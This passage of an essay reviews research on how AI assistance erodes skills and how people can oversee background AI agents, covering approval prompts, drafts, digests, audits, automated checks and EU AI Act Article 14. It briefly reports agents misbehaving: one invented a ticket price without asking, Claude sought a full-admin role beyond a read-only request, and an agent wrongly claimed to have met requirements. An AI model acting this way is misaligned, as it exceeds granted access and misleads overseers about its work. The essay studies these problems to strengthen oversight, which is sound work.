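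The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. That is a gap of 17 percentage points, which means the AI group earned about a quarter fewer marks, though many reports describe it as a 17% lower score. Engineer's Codex gives a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The difference was largest on questions about debugging, the part of the quiz closest to checking an agent's work. The AI group was not significantly faster.

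Because the trial assigned access to AI at random, it is good evidence that access reduced learning. The evidence about which ways of using AI harmed learning is weaker, because the engineers chose how to use it. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40% (InfoQ, 2026). But the engineers who asked conceptual questions may have been more curious or known more to begin with.

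The quiz came right after the tasks, so it doesn't show what either group would have remembered a month later. It also can't show whether engineers who already knew Trio would have forgotten it. The trial supports Bainbridge's worry about the next generation, but provides little evidence about experts.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar effect in a larger trial of about a thousand high school students. A basic GPT-4 tutor raised scores on maths practice problems by 48%, but when the students who had used it later took an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought the students with the tutor were learning more.

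Some learners may sense that AI help is limiting what they learn. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) describes an unfinished laboratory experiment in which programming students with ChatGPT felt more confident about the task and found it simpler, but were less confident that they could use the skills later without help. Experienced people also worry about losing skills, and 64.2% of the practitioners surveyed in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) named skill degradation as a problem with AI tools. These answers show how common the concern is but don't measure how much skill anyone has lost.

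### What expertise adds when an agent does the work

Lost knowledge matters less if people can direct an agent without it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined whether users' knowledge of a task was connected to success in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Other classifiers judged whether the session succeeded. A "verified success" also needed firm evidence, such as passing tests or confirmation from the user.

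Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, while users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. These comparisons adjust for the type and estimated value of the work, among other factors.

The rating measured knowledge of the subject, not of programming. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping program must follow and catches the case it gets wrong. In sessions that produced code, people in software professions reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people outside them. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. People can apparently hand over many of the decisions about how to do the work if they understand what the result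 should be.

Most of the benefit of expertise came between the novice and intermediate levels. If the same pattern holds when skills decline, an expert who gets a little rusty would direct an agent almost as well as before, while a newcomer who never gets past the novice stage would do much worse. That would make skills people never learn a bigger concern than skills they partly forget, but Anthropic did not follow people as their knowledge changed.

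The models in the study rated expertise and success from the same transcript, so a smooth session may make the user look more knowledgeable than she is. A verified success can also contain an error that the tests missed. The study left out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity and which is closest to how a background assistant works.

### Reasons to worry less

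People don't need to keep every skill they hand over. A writer can forget how to format an invoice without becoming worse at judging whether the sum is right. Even in medicine, patients care more about how well the doctor and the AI do together than how well the doctor does alone. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial with over 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the image-reading workload by 44%.

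In a letter about the Polish study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that "skill reallocation" describes the change better than "deskilling". A doctor who relies on AI to spot growths may spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. They consider this shift unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong.

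That is a reasonable standard, but the Polish study did not measure whether doctors used the freed attention well. The pilots didn't always do so, reporting thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, compared with 7% when flying entirely by hand.

Practising with AI can also build skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes a trial with 968 people in which participants practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures, a large gain. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those trained conventionally, but the study covered only six doctors and looked back at existing records. In the communication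 trial, the person did the work and the AI checked it. With a background assistant, the AI usually does the work and the user checks it, so the user mostly practises checking.

Practice at checking may be enough for some purposes. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants got better at finding hidden errors after seeing which ones they had missed. But advanced programmers still did far better than beginners, so practice at checking was not all that mattered. An interviewee in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* who had used AI to build a project with unfamiliar tools could verify what the program did but not the code behind it.

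Checking therefore seems to need some, but not all, of the skills used to do the work. Someone who couldn't write the code could still have caught the program that ignored refunds, if they knew how a refund should affect a balance. But people have mostly learned such things by doing the work. They might learn them from checking instead, if someone regularly told them what they had missed, but no study has yet followed people who learned a job that way.

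### When the assistant finds the work itself

In nearly all of this research, people either asked for the help or were aware of it throughout. The programmers typed questions, the pilots knew which systems were on, and the doctors watched the AI's marks appear on their screens. None of these studies tested how people's skills change when an assistant picks its own tasks and does them out of sight.

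There are good reasons to think skills would fade faster when an assistant acts without being asked. A writer who asks an AI to write an invoice has still noticed that she needs one. If the assistant notices for her, she gets less practice at spotting unpaid work, unusual contract terms and approaching deadlines. The closest parallel is colonoscopy, where AI also takes over the spotting. But those doctors still looked at the bowel themselves and worked without AI on some days, whereas the writer may stop opening her inbox altogether.

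She would also get less feedback. Bainbridge thought people build working knowledge by acting and seeing what happens. When the writer chases a late payment herself, she finds out which clients respond to a polite reminder and which need a phone call. If the assistant does it and reports only that the money has arrived, she doesn't learn what it took to get the client to pay.

On the other hand, an unprompted assistant may mostly take over chores, such as filing receipts, that don't make anyone a better writer. A writer who spends the time she saves on negotiating and writing gets more practice at the work that matters. The assistant's suggestions may also teach her something. If she didn't know that her contract had a notice period, she will learn of it when the assistant warns her that the deadline is near.

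It is hard to tell in advance which chores are safe to hand over, because some provide practice for harder work. Suppose a worker receives 100 emails about contracts in a year, and five of them call for real judgement. If she reads them all, she practises about twice a week. If the assistant handles the other 95, she practises about once every ten weeks, always on a difficult case. She also sees fewer of the ordinary contracts from which she learned what ordinary terms look like. She could probably hand over her receipts without losing any skill she needs, but if she hands over her contracts, she may eventually accept terms she would once have refused.

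## Which designs and rules keep a person able to supervise?

Some products keep people in charge by requiring them to watch the agent work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a "watch mode" in Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, which required users to actively supervise it on sensitive sites such as email. This doesn't suit a background assistant, which works while its user is asleep or busy. Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 other measures that could help people oversee agents, but their paper doesn't test them. Each measure addresses a different failure, so one product may need several.

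### Approving a plan

An agent that asks a person to approve a whole plan, rather than each action, sends fewer prompts and so causes less approval fatigue. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual actions, though not necessarily because they have found errors.

Plans can also be made easier to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions went through without an approval prompt. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A short command that runs a setup program looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises whatever the program contains.

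The drawback of reviewing an agent's plan in advance is that the agent writes it before it starts looking for information. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that lets people edit its plan before it starts. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three of those six users noticed. They could not have caught this in the plan, because the problem arose later.

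### Drafts and undo periods

An assistant that can only read until its user agrees to a change can't cause outside harm before the user knows about the change. OpenAI places this limit on research that a dot chooses to do itself. The assistant can still draft the change.

Drafts also let the user review related changes together, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Suppose the freelance writer's assistant has drafted a calendar entry for her renewal date and a reply to the editor. If she sees only the calendar entry, she may approve it without thinking about the notice period. If she also sees the reply, which mentions the 29 January deadline, she is more likely to notice that the deadline is missing from the calendar.

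A draft gives the writer a chance to find an error, but she may still miss it. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers missed most of the hidden errors in the finished code in front of them. A draft can also influence her judgement, because people are more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people record a decision first. The writer could note the fee she would ask for before opening the assistant's draft. This takes extra effort, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

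With an undo period, the assistant announces an action and carries it out after a delay unless the user cancels. The delay helps only if the user sees the announcement in time. Suppose they check their messages every four hours and the assistant announces actions at random times. With a 30-minute undo period, they would see only about one action in eight before it took effect. With a four-hour period, they would see them all, but every action, such as sending a payment reminder, would be delayed by four hours.

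The two designs also differ when the user is away. If she doesn't open a draft, nothing happens, but if she misses an undo period, the action goes ahead. Undo periods are therefore better for changes she can easily reverse later, such as moving a file, than for emails to clients.

### Digests and questions

A daily or weekly digest reduces interruptions and tells the user about work she would otherwise miss. But some people may check their messages more often between digests, as some employees in Iqbal and Horvitz's study did when they turned off their email alerts. A digest can also arrive too late, such as when an editor wants an answer by noon and the summary comes in the evening, so the assistant needs a rule for urgent messages.

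The digest must also be short enough to read. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a human reviewer can make an agent less safe, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. In the invented example below, an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of which are dangerous.

| Actions sent for review | Dangerous actions among them | Share the reviewer catches | Dangerous actions stopped |
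|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 75% | 6 |
| 500 | 10 | 15% | 1.5 |

The shorter list works better here even though it leaves out two dangerous actions. But this depends on software choosing the right 20, and people don't fully agree on what is risky. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, their agreement was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement). A list that suits one user may therefore leave out actions another would want to see.

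An agent can also stop and ask when it is unsure what the user wants. Several of the Magentic-UI users liked its clarifying questions and wanted more of them, and two wanted the questions combined into one interruption. When the agent asked for approval, some also wanted to be able to suggest an alternative, not just accept or refuse. According to the Singapore document, Amazon's Bedrock Agents similarly let a person change an action's details or add information before it goes ahead.

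This remedy works only when the agent detects its own uncertainty. Magentic-UI made up a ticket price without asking, and the writer's assistant detected no uncertainty about the wrong renewal date. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes a partial solution, in which the software that coordinates the agents can also call for human review when, for example, costs build up or an agent behaves unusually. But an assistant that misreads one email is unlikely to meet either condition.

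### Ways of showing an agent's work

After the aquarium task and others like it, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues looked for better ways to show people what an agent had done. Magentic-UI normally provides a full record of its steps, with explanations and screenshots, which users found long and repetitive. In a second study, 12 people, eight of them from the first, judged whether the agent's finished answers were right. They could still consult the full record, but also had one of three summaries:

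- A flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order.
- A citation summary explained the answer in a short text, with links to screenshots.
- A specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on all answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
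| Specification | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best but took longest. The comparison is rough because each summary came with different tasks, some of which may have been harder.

Comments from the study help explain the flowchart's poor result. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's method looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". The writer could make the same mistake with a payment reminder. It is sensible to find the invoice, copy the sum and write to the client, but the reminder will be wrong if the assistant opens an old version of the invoice.

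For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked a specification to the full record. It marked each requirement with a green tick, yellow question mark or red cross to show whether the agent had met it. Twelve new people each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They had only the full record for four answers and the interface for the other four. The counts in the table are calculated from the published averages.

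| | Full record only | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers people recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers people accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when they recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People found errors faster with the new interface but didn't find more of them. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% because they accepted two more right answers.

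They also became more confident in their mistakes. With only the full record, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than those who accepted a right one, so their doubt was a useful warning. With the new interface, that difference disappeared. The researchers suggest the green ticks may have contributed. They had prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it.

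These results come from very few people. The time saving could be due to chance, and the rise in misplaced confidence is only just larger than chance could explain. Participants could also do the tasks themselves in a browser, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy. The study still gives a good reason not to judge an interface by how confident its users feel.

A specification is harder to use when the assistant chose the task. These participants could compare the answer with a written request. The writer made no request, so her assistant would have to write the requirements itself and mark them as met. She would probably learn more from the list of assumptions. If the assistant told her, "I took this email to be about your other contract", she could correct it immediately.

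### Separate limits on watching and acting

Plan approval, drafts and undo periods apply only when an assistant proposes an action. They wouldn't have helped when the writer's assistant misread the editor's email and did nothing about it. To find that kind of mistake, the writer needs to see when the assistant didn't act and why.

Khan, Ali and Huang (2026), in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, tested SpotMe, a program that could follow a person's screen, speech, and mouse and keyboard use. About every 15 seconds, it chose whether to stay silent, ask if the person wanted help, or help directly. It showed people some of the times it chose to stay silent. Sixteen people used it while exploring a public website with data on fatal use of force by American police.

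Each session lasted about 90 minutes. Participants first used SpotMe with all its senses on and permission to help directly. They then read an audit that explained when it had spoken and, for a selection of moments, why it had stayed silent. Finally, they chose what it could perceive and, separately, how much it could do without being asked.

| Most that SpotMe could do unprompted | Participants |
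|---|---|
| Help directly | 7 |
| Ask first | 4 |
| Stay silent | 2 |
| Depends on the situation | 3 |

Nine people left all three senses on, and four of those nine still limited SpotMe to asking or staying silent. One wanted it to keep following along so that it would already have the context when asked for help. A single "proactivity" setting would not have given these people what they wanted. The equivalent for a background assistant is to have separate settings for which accounts it can read and what it can do in them.

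During the session, three participants took SpotMe's silence for a delay or thought it was waiting for a question, until the audit showed that the silence was a system decision. One participant switched from having SpotMe help directly to having it ask first, partly because the audit would let them review its silences later. The audit also showed people decisions they could object to. One responded to a decision with "Don't stay silent next time", although SpotMe had no button for giving this feedback.

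After learning what SpotMe monitored, one participant highlighted text on purpose so that SpotMe would detect it. Three others expected to need extra effort to make themselves understood if they turned off one of its inputs. Khan and colleagues call this effort "legibility work".

All 16 participants agreed that seeing SpotMe's decisions to stay silent helped them understand it. But the study didn't test whether they got better at finding its mistakes, and the Magentic-UI results show that people can feel more certain without getting better at finding mistakes. The audit is also an explanation written for users and may not reflect why the model stayed silent.

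The final choices may not last either. Everyone began with the most permissive settings, and seven people ended with the assistant still allowed to help directly, perhaps partly because that was the default. Participants used a researcher's computer, so they weren't deciding whether to let an assistant read their own email. Everyone also saw the audit before the settings, so the study can't show that the audit changed people's choices.

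Two participants wanted SpotMe to help directly with unfamiliar material but to ask first once they knew the subject. This arrangement is convenient, but it gives the assistant the most freedom when the user is least able to spot its errors.

An audit for a background assistant would need to be selective, since few people would read an explanation of every dismissed email. A digest could include the emails the assistant dismissed with the least confidence and a few other dismissed emails chosen at random.

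### Practice without the assistant

Better displays don't help a user who no longer knows what a normal contract looks like. To preserve this knowledge, Mitchell and colleagues recommend having people regularly work without AI, or rotating them between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task.

The research on skills gives this idea some indirect support. In a study by Casner and colleagues, airline pilots did worst at a skill none of them practised. But pilots who had trained with puzzling instrument readings handled failed instruments no better than the others. Practice probably needs to include varied cases and show people what they missed.

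For example, the writer could handle all her contract emails herself one week in eight, then compare her decisions with what the assistant would have done. If she spends three hours a week on these emails, the practice would take about 20 hours a year. She would see ordinary contracts as well as difficult ones, and might discover that the assistant had been dismissing messages she considers important. But a one-off mistake has only a one in eight chance of falling in a practice week.

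A company could also plant errors in an agent's work and tell people afterwards which ones they missed. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers found more errors in their second round, after this kind of feedback. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring employees' oversight is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge performance. People may also learn to find the planted errors without getting better at finding real ones. The company also has to remove every planted error before the work reaches a client.

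### Should software take over the approvals?

Anthropic has replaced most of its approval prompts with auto mode, an automated check. The argument for this is that software can compare every action with the user's request without the fatigue that affects people. In one internal case that Anthropic reports, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and auto mode caught the mismatch. Anthropic chose this example, so it doesn't show how often the check succeeds.

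In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode also caught far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools on his own website, agrees that it is better than constantly asking people for approval. But he points out that it still missed 11%, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

Without auto mode, some users would bypass permission checks entirely. Anthropic says its customer Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing engineers to do this.

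Supporters also expect people to spend the attention they save on more important decisions. Google Labs' *The future of agentic coding is focus* argues that because human attention is limited, agents should maintain situational awareness while people steer. It offers no data showing that people steer better this way. The user also won't share the agent's awareness unless the agent tells her what she needs to know.

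The objection is that approval prompts keep people in regular contact with the work. Even a developer who approves too readily learns something about which files the agent is changing. Without prompts, she may hear from the agent only when it has finished or when the automated check has blocked it repeatedly. She then has to judge an unusual problem with little recent knowledge of the work, the position Bainbridge described in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues don't discuss Anthropic's change of default, but their argument that people lose awareness as they intervene less supports the objection. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that oversight can weaken long before any visible failure, so an organisation may not notice the loss.

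Both sides recommend combining automated checks with human review. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks, as a supplement to human review, for anything that doesn't require judgement. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. They differ mainly over whether people will be ready for those reviews if software handles everything else.

For programming, the case against relying on prompts is strong. The testers missed most of the dangerous commands, so prompts were a poor safety check. Many prompts also showed commands without their effects, which made them a poor way to stay informed. But removing prompts doesn't by itself give people a better source of information. Anthropic has not published figures on whether people in auto mode read plans or finished work more carefully. If auto mode is why they produce more pull requests, some of the time saved has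 gone into creating more work to review.

A sensible division of labour would have software do the repetitive checks, such as whether an action stays within the permissions the user set. The user would approve the plan, review the combined changes at the end and make any decision that is hard to reverse. She would also look closely at an ordinary job from time to time, so that she has some familiarity with the work when something unusual happens.

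This is harder to arrange for a background assistant. Auto mode checks whether an action fits what the user intended, and with Claude Code it can usually compare the action with her request. When an assistant finds its own task, there is no request. Software can check that a payment reminder matches the invoice, but the invoice doesn't show whether the writer wants to send one.

### What Article 14 requires

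For some uses of AI, European law will require companies to make human oversight possible. Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems. It requires the provider, usually the company that develops a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The law calls an organisation that uses the system a deployer. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people it puts in charge of oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

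- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing, migration, border control and asylum uses.

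*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes two groups of high-risk systems. One is stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The other is AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. An assistant that sends a freelance writer's invoices probably belongs to neither group. If an employer used the same assistant to rank job applicants, Article 14 would probably apply.

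These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, the law firm Cooley reports. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. High-risk systems already on the market by then will have to meet the requirements only if their design later changes substantially. The law doesn't explain what counts as substantial, according to Cobalt, another law firm. This could matter a great deal for AI agents because their makers often change the underlying model.

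The AI Act's requirement on automation bias is weaker than it may seem. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that providers have to enable awareness of the bias, and that the Act divides responsibility for reducing it unevenly between providers and deployers. A provider might try to meet the requirement with a warning or a training course. But Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, so an overseer can know about it and still approve a bad decision.

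### Who takes the blame?

In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher on algorithms and public policy, examined 41 policies. He concluded that the policies rely on people to do things that the evidence suggests they can't, such as reliably recognising when an algorithm is wrong. He argued that these policies can make matters worse, because the promise of human oversight makes a flawed system seem acceptable and helps vendors and government agencies avoid accountability. Green wanted agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that people can oversee it.

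He was writing about government decisions, but the experiments with approval prompts and agent-written code support his doubts about what people can catch. The programmers did fix some of the hidden errors, so the experiments don't show that human oversight is always useless.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples was Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to deal with unreliable airspeed readings.

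Approval prompts could put users in the same position. Suppose the writer approves a calendar change at breakfast and later finds that it left out her notice deadline. The assistant misidentified what mattered in the email and wrote a misleading request, but the log records that she clicked "approve". Article 14 could have a similar effect at work, because an employee who had a stop button and a warning about automation bias may look responsible for whatever she failed to stop.

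Defenders of such laws can reply that Article 14 puts the first duty on the provider. If people can't oversee a system effectively, the provider has not met the requirement, however many warnings the system displays. This would give companies a reason to test their designs on real users and improve them before selling them.

The strength of this reply depends on how authorities check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on how well oversight works. A checklist might cover only whether the product has a stop button, an explanation of its output and a warning about automation bias. In an experiment, researchers could plant errors and count how many of them users find, which is close to the evidence Green asked for. The new Magentic-UI interface would probably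 do well on a checklist because it has explanations, linked evidence and clear marks for each requirement, but its users missed 11 of 24 wrong answers in an experiment.
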